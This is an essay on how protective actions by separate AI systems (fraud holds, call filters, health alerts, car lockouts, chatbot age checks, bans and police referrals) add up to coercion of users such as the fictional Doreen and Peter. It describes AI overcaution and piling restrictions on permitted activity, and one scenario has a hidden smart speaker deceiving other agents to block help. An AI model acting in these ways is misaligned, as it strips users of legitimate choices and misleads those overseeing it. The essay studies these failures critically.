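# When protective actions by separate AI assistants add up to coercion

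## How separate protective actions can add up to control over a person

Many people now have several AI systems watching for harm to them. Software at the bank checks their payments for fraud, the phone screens calls from strangers, a watch checks their pulse and a camera in the car looks for signs of drowsiness. Any of these systems may take a *protective action*, a step to prevent harm to the user or to others, such as a warning, a delay, a block, a refusal or a report to a relative. A protective action that removes an option from the user, or makes it much harder to use, is a *restriction*. The systems mostly belong to different companies and none controls the others, so nobody plans their *combined effect*, which is what their actions do to the user when taken together. That effect can be much worse than any single action would suggest. A person may end the day unable to pay, travel,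 reach her bank or refuse help, although no one intended this.

Here, an *assistant* is any AI system that acts for or towards a particular user, whether a chatbot, an agent that performs tasks, or software in a bank, car or home. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses "advanced AI assistants" more narrowly, for agents that converse in ordinary language and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. The wider sense suits this problem better because the narrower one leaves out systems such as a fraud detector, which works for the bank.

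### An invented example

The following day is fiction. Doreen is 74 and lives alone. Her sister needs £4,000 by five o'clock for the deposit on a flat.

At 9:10 Doreen orders the transfer. Her sister has just opened a new account, so the bank doesn't recognise the payee, and the sum is many times what Doreen usually sends. The bank's fraud detector holds the payment. The bank messages her to say that someone will ring to check, and that a short conversation will release the money.

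At 9:40 the bank calls Doreen from a number she hasn't saved. Her son switched on her phone's call filter last year after a run of scam calls. The filter asks the caller for a name and a reason, the bank's automatic dialler gives neither, and the call goes to voicemail without ringing. The same thing happens at 10:25. When Doreen finds the messages, she ignores the number in them and rings the one on her card, as fraud leaflets advise. After 25 minutes in a queue, she learns that because two checks have failed, she must now bring identification to a branch.

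By 11:20, her watch has recorded a high pulse for some time while she sat still. Her health assistant classifies this as possible illness, advises rest and alerts her son.

The branch is nine miles away and closes at three. At 12:05 she gets into the car. It combines its camera's view of her face with the night's sleep record and the morning's pulse from her watch, then displays a fatigue warning and will not start until the readings improve.

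At 12:20 she sets off for the bus, flustered, and leaves the front door open. The home assistant reports the open door to her son, who now has two alerts within an hour. He rings, and the call gets through because she has saved his number. He asks her to go home and lie down until he can get there at six, and she goes home.

By evening, Doreen's sister has lost the flat. Doreen could not send the money, take the bank's call or drive to the branch. It had also become hard to refuse her son, because he had evidence that she was ill and confused, and her protests sounded like more of it. Nothing had been wrong with her or the payment, so each protective action was a *false alarm*, meaning that it was triggered when the feared harm was not coming.

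In theory, she could have switched off the call filter at half past nine or ordered a taxi at noon. But to switch off the filter, she would have had to know that it was the obstacle, and she got no message from the bank or the phone explaining that.

### Why each step would pass review

Suppose a different reviewer examines each step and sees only that step. The hold closely resembles one that British law allows. Since 30 October 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), payment firms may delay a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and need more time to enquire. Banks previously had to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* gives the extra time as up to 72 hours and cites an estimated £460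 million lost to fraud in a year. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and explain how to unblock the payment. It must also compensate her for interest or late fees, but this would not cover the loss of a flat. The reviewer of this step would find a short, explained and reversible delay.

The call filter and the health alert are both ordinary features. Call Screening, which Apple (2025) introduced in iOS 26, asks unknown callers for a name and a reason before the phone rings, and users can also send all unknown callers straight to voicemail. An Apple Watch can notify its wearer when their heart rate stays above a chosen threshold, and Apple's *Share your data in Health on iPhone* explains that relatives with whom the wearer shares health data can see those notifications too. SmartThings (2026), Samsung's connected-home service, notifies people about their ageing parents' activities,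 and reporting an open door would be a small addition. Samsung stresses that the parent chooses what to share and can stop at any time.

The car is the most speculative part. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counts drowsiness as a form of impairment, along with alcohol and distraction. A 2021 law directs the agency to require technology that can prevent or limit driving when it detects impairment, but no such rule exists yet. NHTSA explains why in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress concerned mainly with alcohol. Americans make some 227 billion car trips a year, and even a detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes, stopping some sober drivers and missing some drunk ones. Still, a reviewer who weighed a delayed errand against a crash might well approve the car's refusal to start.

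So five reviewers could each approve a step without making any mistake about it. Engineers have made this point more generally. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof for one class of cases. Most of this literature, however, concerns agents that pass messages or divide up a task. Doreen's bank and her phone exchanged nothing beyond a failed call, but their actions had a combined effect on her.

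The Approximate Mind's *The Confluence of Influence*, an essay with no named author, comes closer to Doreen's situation. It follows a fictional older woman, Margaret, through a morning with five uncoordinated systems, including a health app, a grocery service and an insurer's risk model. The essay compares them to her seven medicines. A doctor had good reason to prescribe each one, but together they leave her dizzy and tired, and at least with medicines a pharmacist is supposed to check for interactions. Margaret's systems influence her mood and her shopping, but she can still overrule them, as she does when she cooks the bacon she likes, whereas Doreen's systems took options away.

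### Five ways the sum exceeds the parts

1. *Closed routes.* A restriction on one route is easier to accept when others lead to the same end. Separate restrictions can close those routes one at a time, as Doreen lost the app, then the telephone, then the drive to the branch.
2. *Lost safeguards.* One assistant removes the alternative that made another's restriction acceptable. The bank's hold was tolerable because a phone call would end it, and the filter stopped the phone call.
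3. *Reaction as evidence.* A restriction upsets the user, and another assistant treats the upset as a new sign of danger. Doreen's pulse rose because of the hold, and the rise brought on the next two steps.
4. *Double counting.* Several assistants act on one signal, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The pulse that meant illness to the health assistant also counted as fatigue in the car, which made this a *correlated error*: a mistake several assistants make together because they rely on the same signal, model or assumption.
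5. *Slow lifting.* Software can impose a restriction in a second, while *lifting* it, which may fall to the assistant, the provider, the user or an outside body, tends to need proof and a human being. Restrictions therefore accumulate faster than they clear.

American telephone rules provide a real example of lost safeguards. A 2024 order of the Federal Communications Commission protects people from unwanted automated calls and texts. In a January 2026 filing, the American Bankers Association (2026) and seven other trade groups objected to one of its provisions, which they also wanted to delay. Under that provision, a customer who replies "stop" to a late-payment reminder would also stop receiving the bank's fraud alerts and login codes by phone and text. The banks had costs to avoid, but the National Consumer Law Center had joined the association in raising concerns about how the order would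 treat such requests. An older letter, the American Bankers Association's *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation*, describes a problem very like Doreen's filter, in which call-blocking services mislabel or block lawful calls, including fraud alerts.

Evidence for the third and fourth mechanisms is weaker. Margaret, like Doreen, is fictional. In her example, a monitor records her heart rate climbing as she reads a story about strokes that her news feed selected, and her blood pressure reading reaches both her daughter and her insurer. The spread of early errors has some experimental support. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when language models deliberate in sequence, early judgments pass from one model to the next whether or not they are correct. Those models read one another's answers rather than sharing a sensor, but the false appearance of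 agreement is similar.

Restrictions that are slow to be lifted are easy to find. Google reviews at most two appeals for some violations, according to its page *Your account is disabled*. In China, a food blogger had all her bank accounts frozen at once and had to work out why for herself, China Digital Times reports. Anti-fraud police had decided to freeze them, so her case is evidence of how hard it can be to undo a restriction, but not evidence about AI judgment.

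### Neighbouring problems

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes collusion as several agents coordinating to get around safety limits that apply to each of them, and distinguishes it from failures in which agents work at cross-purposes. Doreen's day is an example of the second kind of failure, and her assistants' logs contain no secret messages.

A controlling partner can use the same devices to trap someone, and the result may feel identical to the person trapped. The difference is that one person intends it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for human-like AI systems, notes that domestic violence can narrow a person's options in advance, so that a choice that appears free is made under coercion. Intent can be hard to detect. Doreen's son switched on the filter and received the alerts, and the device logs would be exactly the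 same if his motives had been bad.

A single assistant can also be overprotective. In December 2025, a Taipei bank's AI system wrongly froze a customer's account, and the customer protested by making 50 small withdrawals at the counter, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025). A better detector or a quicker appeal would have solved that customer's problem, but Doreen's could occur even if each of her assistants stayed within an error rate that everyone accepted.

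One assistant can also reduce a person's control without blocking anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to follow, word for word, scripts that an assistant had written for their personal decisions. An assistant can also reduce a third party's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant helping one user in a grid world shared with a bystander, and found that it eroded the bystander's ability to act in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments. Neither study examines several assistants restricting the same person.

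### The nearest real case, and four questions

No documented case shows all the elements at once, with separately run assistants each taking a defensible step and together leaving one person stuck. Even *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), which tells a story about a teenager surrounded by five connected objects, presents that story as a probe and says it is not a prediction.

The closest real case involves one company. The Independent reports that in February 2021 Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father, known only as Mark, who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. His phone had backed up the pictures automatically, and Google's checks for child abuse material flagged them. Mark lost his email, contacts and photos, and also his phone number, because Google ran his phone plan. Gizmodo adds that he could then no longer receive security codes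 for his accounts with other companies. The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but 9to5Google reports that they could not reach him to say so because the number they had was disabled. Google still rejected his appeals. The case involved closed routes, lost safeguards and slow lifting of restrictions, and other companies' login checks made matters worse. But a single decision started it, and no second assistant judged him.

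The evidence is therefore scattered across fiction, product rules, statutes, court rulings, a formal model and experiments. The same four questions apply to each source.

*How does the sum arise?* The five mechanisms above are the candidates, and a case may show only one of them.

*Is it coercion?* *Coercion* is control that leaves a person no acceptable alternative, though philosophers and lawyers dispute whether it needs a coercer.

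*Override authority* is the recognised power to cancel a protective action, even one that the assistant still rates as correct. Formal authority is not enough. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, authority to act and a procedure to follow. In Doreen's case, these were split between different people. Staff at the branch could release the payment but didn't know about the filter, and her son saw the alerts but had no say over the bank. *Deference*, an assistant's willingness to wait for a human's decision or be stopped by it (called corrigibility in the technical literature), would not have solved this, because each assistant might have deferred to a different person. Doreen had no *coordinator*, an agent or person who can see what several assistants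 do and has authority over it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy multi-agent systems to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. That advice is meant for deployers, but nobody deployed Doreen's five assistants as a set. There is also no established method for measuring how such a set affects a person in Doreen's position.

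## A published scenario: five connected objects watching one teenager

Doreen's assistants never shared information, but her day might not have gone better if they had. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, by Kwon Ko of Stanford and Hyoungwook Jin of the University of Michigan, tells a story about assistants that do share it. The story is design fiction, which researchers invent to explore a technology before anyone builds it. It is useful because in it several systems observe a person correctly, agree with one another and are still wrong.

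Peter is fourteen. Other pupils are bullying him, he has become depressed, and he has told no one. His parents have noticed a change and put it down to his age. Five objects around him can sense, judge and send messages: a desk and a cafeteria tray at school, a lamp and a bed at home, and the phone he carries between the two.

The tray registers that Peter has left three lunches in a row almost untouched and asks the desk if it has noticed anything. The desk replies that he is typing more slowly and staying out of group discussions. The phone adds that his outgoing messages are down 80 percent, and the bed at his home reports that he falls asleep at two in the morning with a raised heart rate. The objects compare their confidence levels, which range from 70 to 90 percent, and discuss what to do. The phone prefers to wait, but the bed argues that three weeks of bad sleep are already harming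 him. They vote four to one to act. After considering whether to involve a school counsellor or change his surroundings, they choose the gentlest option they can find, a message to his parents: "Peter might be going through a difficult time."

This is a mild protective action. It takes no option away from Peter, so the story shows little about coercion. It shows more about how a group of assistants reaches a conclusion and who can stop it. Peter has no vote and no chance to answer before the message goes out.

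### Accurate observations, wrong conclusion

Ko and Jin then give the same events a different cause. Peter has taken up a competitive game that his friends play, and he is not depressed. He skips lunch to practise and eats energy bars, which the tray can't weigh. He reads strategy guides under the desk. His texts have nearly stopped because his friends use voice chat, and he is awake at 2 a.m. because he is playing with them. The objects hold the same discussion, take the same vote and send the same message. Ko and Jin write that "every observation was accurate; every inference was wrong." Peter's parents confront him, and he starts leaving his phone in his locker.

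An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 5 percent of boys like Peter are depressed, so the odds are 1 to 19 before any object reports a signal. Suppose also that each of the five signals is four times as likely in a depressed boy as in one who isn't depressed. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four. Together, the five multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which gives odds of 1,024 to 19, or a probability of about 98 percent.

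The signals are independent if, among depressed boys, one signal does not make the others more likely, and the same holds among boys who are not depressed. Gaming breaks this condition. Suppose that all five signals follow from one habit, staying up late, and that depressed boys are four times as likely as other boys to have it. Once the bed has detected that Peter is up late, the other four objects add no evidence of depression, because any boy with that habit would produce their readings too. The odds of depression therefore rise fourfold only once, to 4 to 19, or about 17 percent.

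Both calculations use the same five readings, but one gives 17 percent and the other 98 percent. A parent who saw 17 percent might ask Peter how things are going and believe his answer, but to a parent who saw 98 percent, his denial would look like a symptom.

A factor of four is a little generous for a single signal. In *Meal Timing and Depression Among Chinese Children and Adolescents*, 26.6 percent of those who screened positive for depressive symptoms skipped breakfast, against 9 percent of the others, a factor of about three. In *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2026) combined phone-sensor data with London pupils' daily answers about matters such as mood and loneliness. Peter's objects collect no such answers. Even with them, the model identified 71 percent of the pupils at high risk of mental-health difficulties and wrongly flagged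 29 percent of the rest, so a pupil at high risk was only about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as one who was not. A flag from that model would raise a starting probability of 5 percent to about 11 percent.

Wearable devices look much better in a review by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*. Its pooled figures imply that a positive result is about 13 times more likely in someone with depression than in someone without it. But 11 of the 16 studies used the same public dataset. For predicting depressive episodes, which is closer to what Peter's bed is meant to do, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

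The idea of a common cause also has some support. *Screen use, sleep duration, daytime somnolence, and academic failure in school-aged adolescents*, a survey in Argentina, linked console gaming to shorter sleep and more daytime sleepiness, and sleepiness to lower marks. The links were weak, but they involve the same things that a bed and a desk would pick up. Sleepiness affected 71 percent of the sample, so it could hardly single anyone out. A boy who games all night can also be depressed, though. In the London data, heavier use of entertainment apps went with worse scores on all four of the problems studied, including suicidal thoughts.

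### Five false alarms at once

So far the objects have only sent a message. Correlation does more harm when each object can impose a restriction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five systems wrongly restricts a user in 2 percent of months.

| | Independent errors | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm | 9.6% of months | 2% of months |
| All five at once | about 3 months in a billion | 2% of months |
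| Average number of false alarms per month | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The 9.6 percent is 1 − 0.98⁵, and the 3 in a billion is 0.02⁵. With independent errors, the user runs into a false alarm a little more than once a year, and the other four systems are nearly always working normally at the time. With one shared trigger, false alarms are less frequent, but each one involves all five systems. In a population of a million, that would happen to about 20,000 people a month. The 2 percent is an upper limit, and the rate would be lower for systems that overlap only in part.

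The last row is a problem for anyone who reviews such systems one at a time. Each system has a 2 percent error rate in both columns, and the average number of false alarms is the same. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a single system's record whether a user suffers scattered nuisances or occasionally loses everything at once.

### Quorum, escalation and accountability

Ko and Jin end with nine open questions and do not claim to answer them. Three bear directly on who controls the outcome.

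One is the quorum, the number of objects that must agree before the group acts. They suggest that it might rise with the stakes or fall when an action is easy to reverse. A higher quorum protects well against independent errors but not against an error that all the objects share. Tests suggest that language models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, and their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.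 By Kohli's measure, a panel of five was equivalent to about two independent votes. If Peter's five signals were also equivalent to two, the 98 percent would fall to about 46 percent.

Better models don't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones brought in more independent information. Peter's objects could do better than these judges because they sense different things, while the judges all read the same text. But they could also do worse if their readings have a common cause in Peter's life and they interpret it with similar models.

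A demanding quorum brings the opposite danger. In another version of the story, Peter really is struggling. The phone can see that he is active late at night on Discord, a chat service, and is 90 percent confident that he is merely socialising in a new way. The bed is 90 percent confident that something is wrong. They cannot show each other their evidence, because platform terms bind the phone and health-data rules bind the bed. The vote splits two against two, with the lamp abstaining, and days pass without Peter getting help. In the gaming version, the Discord activity would have helped show that he was fine. Here it misleads the phone, so no fixed rule for weighing it works in both versions.

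Voting also works only if the voters are honest. In the last version, Peter buys a smart speaker, and the lamp and the bed vote to admit it because they cannot hear. Its software secretly serves someone who wants to prevent any intervention. Whenever concern rises, the speaker reports that Peter sounds fine. If the group averages its members' estimates, five honest estimates of 85 percent and one false estimate of 20 percent give 74 percent, which may be below the threshold for acting. The speaker can also falsely report crying so often that the others learn to ignore it.

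The objects must also decide when to escalate, which means involving a human being. Ko and Jin observe that objects which always escalate are mere dashboards, while objects which never do risk overreach. Their story treats a message to the parents as gentle, but whether it is gentle depends on what the recipient does next. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports a real case in which Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' accounts, picked up a Tennessee girl's offensive joke in a chat with friends. The police arrested her that morning, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the purpose was early intervention and that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those may have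 saved a life, but the software's designers did not control whether an alert led to confinement.

Accountability is harder still, because the blame for a harmful collective decision might lie with the desk, the procedure that combined the reports or a manufacturer. Ko and Jin propose audit trails, shared liability and clear ownership. An audit trail would help with the lying speaker. In the gaming version, though, it would show five correct readings and a properly conducted vote. The mistake would be the assumption that five readings were five separate pieces of evidence, and no one can be held accountable for that assumption unless someone is first made responsible for it.

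### Whether assistants should share what they observe

There is a serious argument for letting the objects communicate with each other. A teacher sees Peter at school, his parents see him at home, and neither sees enough to recognise a pattern. Ko and Jin add that the people who would gain most are those least able to ask for help, such as children, old people living alone and people with cognitive disabilities. According to figures that Kadirvelu and colleagues cite, only 18 to 34 percent of young people with significant symptoms seek professional help.

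However, agents that confer may still not share all the relevant facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 puzzles in which the facts known to every agent point to a wrong answer, and finding the right one requires facts scattered among individual agents. In one, a group must choose where to evacuate, and only one agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Groups of language models chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single model given all the facts. The groups relied on what everyone already knew and did not ask what else anyone might know. On a subset of 18 puzzles, making each agent disclose everything it knew at the start raised one model's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent.

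*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different weakness. Across 1,620 experiments, agents exchanged information readily but failed to combine it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, rewarded small models for messages that raised the probability their teammates gave to the right answer, and scores rose on both sets of tests. So it seems that engineers can reduce this failure through training, whichever weakness causes it.

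Peter's false positive would remain even with the improvement. In the puzzles, some member of the group always has the decisive fact, but in the story no object has information about the energy bars or can detect him laughing into his headset. Full disclosure would therefore only give the objects a more complete record of the same misleading signs. Peter does know these facts, and Ko and Jin's possible remedies include asking for context before judging. That seems the best of them, though a boy who has hidden his bullying for a month may well say that he is fine.

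Sharing information can also create the correlation that makes the objects' agreement worthless. When the tray reports missed meals to the desk, the desk looks for a particular kind of trouble, and its judgment is no longer independent. The objects could avoid this part of the problem by recording their judgments separately before comparing them, but any common cause behind their readings would remain.

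The other problem is surveillance. Peter never agreed to let anyone compare his lunches with his sleep. Many teenagers would refuse if given a choice. Of the 103 pupils who installed the London app, 36 turned on none of its sensors. Schools already monitor pupils at home without connected objects that share information. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. It found 12 that reported watching pupils around the clock outside school, but only six that reported having a team of people to check what the software flagged. Lurye reports that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts as nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. The officials also credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

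Such errors also weaken the protection. Once Peter leaves his phone in his locker, the group loses the only object that connected school to home, so it will be less able to protect him if he later does become depressed.

Another option is to replace the separate assistants with one. Chandra and Navneet (2025) propose this for households in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* and report fewer safety violations than with several agents. Their evaluation is preliminary, and their abstract and introduction give different figures, so the result is weak evidence. A single household agent would also hold all the data in one place and would still have no data from the school day.

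### If the objects never confer

Most people's assistants are more like Doreen's than Peter's. Suppose the same five objects belonged to five companies and shared no data. No one would compute the mistaken 98 percent estimate. Each object would have its own weak signal and threshold for acting, and many would do nothing.

Late nights still affect what the tray, the desk, the phone and the bed record, though, so their false alarms still tend to fall in the same week. But nobody is in a position to notice the coincidence. There is no vote in which the phone could dissent, and nobody compares the available responses and picks the mildest. The phone might block apps after eleven while the desk's software has a counsellor keep Peter in at lunch. Either measure is defensible, but together they cut him off from the friends he plays with, and he would then appear more withdrawn in the data from both.

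Corrections do not spread reliably either. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a camera system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun. According to the school system's timeline in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert came at 7:04 in the evening and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know about the cancellation according to The Baltimore Banner, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Police handcuffed and searched the boy. Only one AI system was involved, and people made the later mistakes. But if a cancellation can fail to reach a colleague in the same school system, it is unlikely to reach a different company's product unless someone has arranged for that.

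This suggests that assistants could share less than they do in Peter's story. They could tell one another which restrictions are in force, and when one has ended, without passing on the observations behind them. Doreen's bank needed to know that her phone was blocking unknown callers, but it didn't need her pulse readings. A list of restrictions would still reveal something about a person, and someone would have to maintain it, but it would reveal far less than a record of Peter's meals, messages and sleep.

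## Chatbot and account safeguards, and how a user gets them lifted

Chatbots already do much of what the five fictional objects around Peter do. A chatbot can infer something about a user from her habits, limit what she can ask for, and alert her parents or, through the company's staff, the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish enough about these safeguards to show what triggers most of them and who can lift them.

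### Why the companies act early

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff closed the account but did not tell the police because, as OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister, they had not found "credible and imminent planning". According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, eight people died. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account, and some had wanted to call the police.

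OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that it kept a high threshold for police referrals because frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. After the shooting, it promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT, because the shooter had opened a second account.

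In a later case, OpenAI's early report to the FBI led to a Florida man's arrest in May 2026. He had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police checked on the woman and found that he had been harassing her since she left him, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on American coverage. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

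Companies also face legal pressure. OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*), and a company in that position risks more from a missed danger than from a false alarm. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, warns that a legal duty to report would make companies even more cautious and flood the police with ambiguous cases. It adds that in Tumbler Ridge the police knew of the shooter's mental-health crises and of guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. This is a reason to share more than a list of restrictions, at least when lives are at risk.

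### Age checks

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics she raises, the hours she uses it and the age of her account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account that looks like a minor's is moved into a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens. An adult's account can be moved even if she has already given her true date of birth. Koh (2026) dates the teen version to August 2026 in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*. It limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and material on extreme dieting, among other things. The user gets an email and a prompt, and can lift the restriction by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

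OpenAI concedes that its age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rate. A 1 percent error rate among adults would put 1 million of every 100 million into the teen version. In *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI promised these adults a "fast, simple way" to regain full access, but it later warned on its help page that the option to verify one's age may appear in the app for people who cannot use it.

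A wrong guess about age may soon trigger other restrictions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company is working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a similar problem for people who belong to several protected groups, such as a grieving 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone. If a system applies the strictest rule available, her vulnerabilities become a "compound restriction".

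Claude is for adults only, and Anthropic relies partly on other companies to enforce that. New laws in some US states require app stores to verify ages and share them with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude app blocks anyone Apple's or Google's app store identifies as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct the store's record or override the restriction, so it sends users to Apple or Google. They may also need help from the parent who set up their account.

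Proving one's age to regain an account can be hard. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision Apple users, Seamus (2026) describes losing access to a Claude account in May 2026 because Anthropic had found signs that a child was using it. The face scan kept failing, and Seamus did not yet have an identity document. In November, about 200 days after losing access, Seamus reported getting back in with a state ID, a new phone with a better camera, an identity app and a school laptop to display a code for the phone to scan. Seamus does not give an age, so Anthropic may have been right to pause the account in May, but a blind adult would have met the same obstacles.

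### Alerts and reports to the police

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains. Adults can name a trusted contact of their own. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

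1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation herself.
3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

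This is more respectful of the user than most of the safeguards here, because she chooses the recipient and can remove them at any time. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots should owe users the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, and should tell third parties nothing without explicit permission except in extraordinary circumstances. This safeguard comes close to that standard. But the user can't take back a message once it has been sent. OpenAI admits that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, and Doreen's afternoon showed how an alert can make a relative discount what the person herself says.

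Alerts can also fail to arrive. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in four countries, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that parental alerts varied between them. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a ChatGPT test in which two of four linked parents got no warning of deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. A family could get a false alarm and later get no alert in a real crisis.

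OpenAI refers users to the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI also has not said how many of the referrals proved justified. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Anthropic has reported users too, and Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. OpenAI describes an appeal process for bans but none for referrals, and by the time a user learned of a referral, an appeal to OpenAI would probably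 be too late to stop the police.

### Refusals and bans

A refusal is usually easy to get around. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four chatbots in May and June 2026. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. Such differences are bad for safety because anyone with a harmful aim can try the next chatbot, but they also mean that a user with a legitimate question who is refused by one chatbot can usually get help from another. The audit compared the chatbots but did not examine what happens to a person who uses all four.

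Bans go further, since OpenAI may also close a user's other accounts and try to stop her from opening new ones. A mistaken ban can therefore cut her off from everything she does through the company. She can appeal, but OpenAI promises only to reply "as promptly as possible", whereas it aims to review a possible self-harm alert within an hour. Anthropic also warns in *Safeguards warnings and appeal* that replies may be slow, but it lets most banned users log in to export their data, which makes a wrongful ban less harmful.

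Only Anthropic's figures give some idea of how often a ban is mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6 percent of appeals. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent of appeals. Bans rose about eightfold between the two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold.

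Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some knew the ban was right, and others perhaps didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble. If uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones, the half-year total would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans rather than 42,000. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but nothing published narrows it down.

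Companies can lift restrictions quickly when they recognise their own mistake. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, and Pulsetic's status log, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), shows that the problem took 2 hours and 42 minutes to resolve. But in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that appeals were failing after a bug of this kind. OpenAI's support team replies that the bug was real and asks anyone still locked out to open a ticket. A user who appeals individually has to make the case herself, and she may not know whether a rule, a bug or a stranger using her password caused the ban.

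| Safeguard | Trigger | Who is told | Published error figures | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's teen version | Signals suggest the user is under 18 | The user | None | Selfie or ID sent to Persona |
| Claude app's age block | App store identifies the user as under 18 | The user | None | Apple or Google corrects the record |
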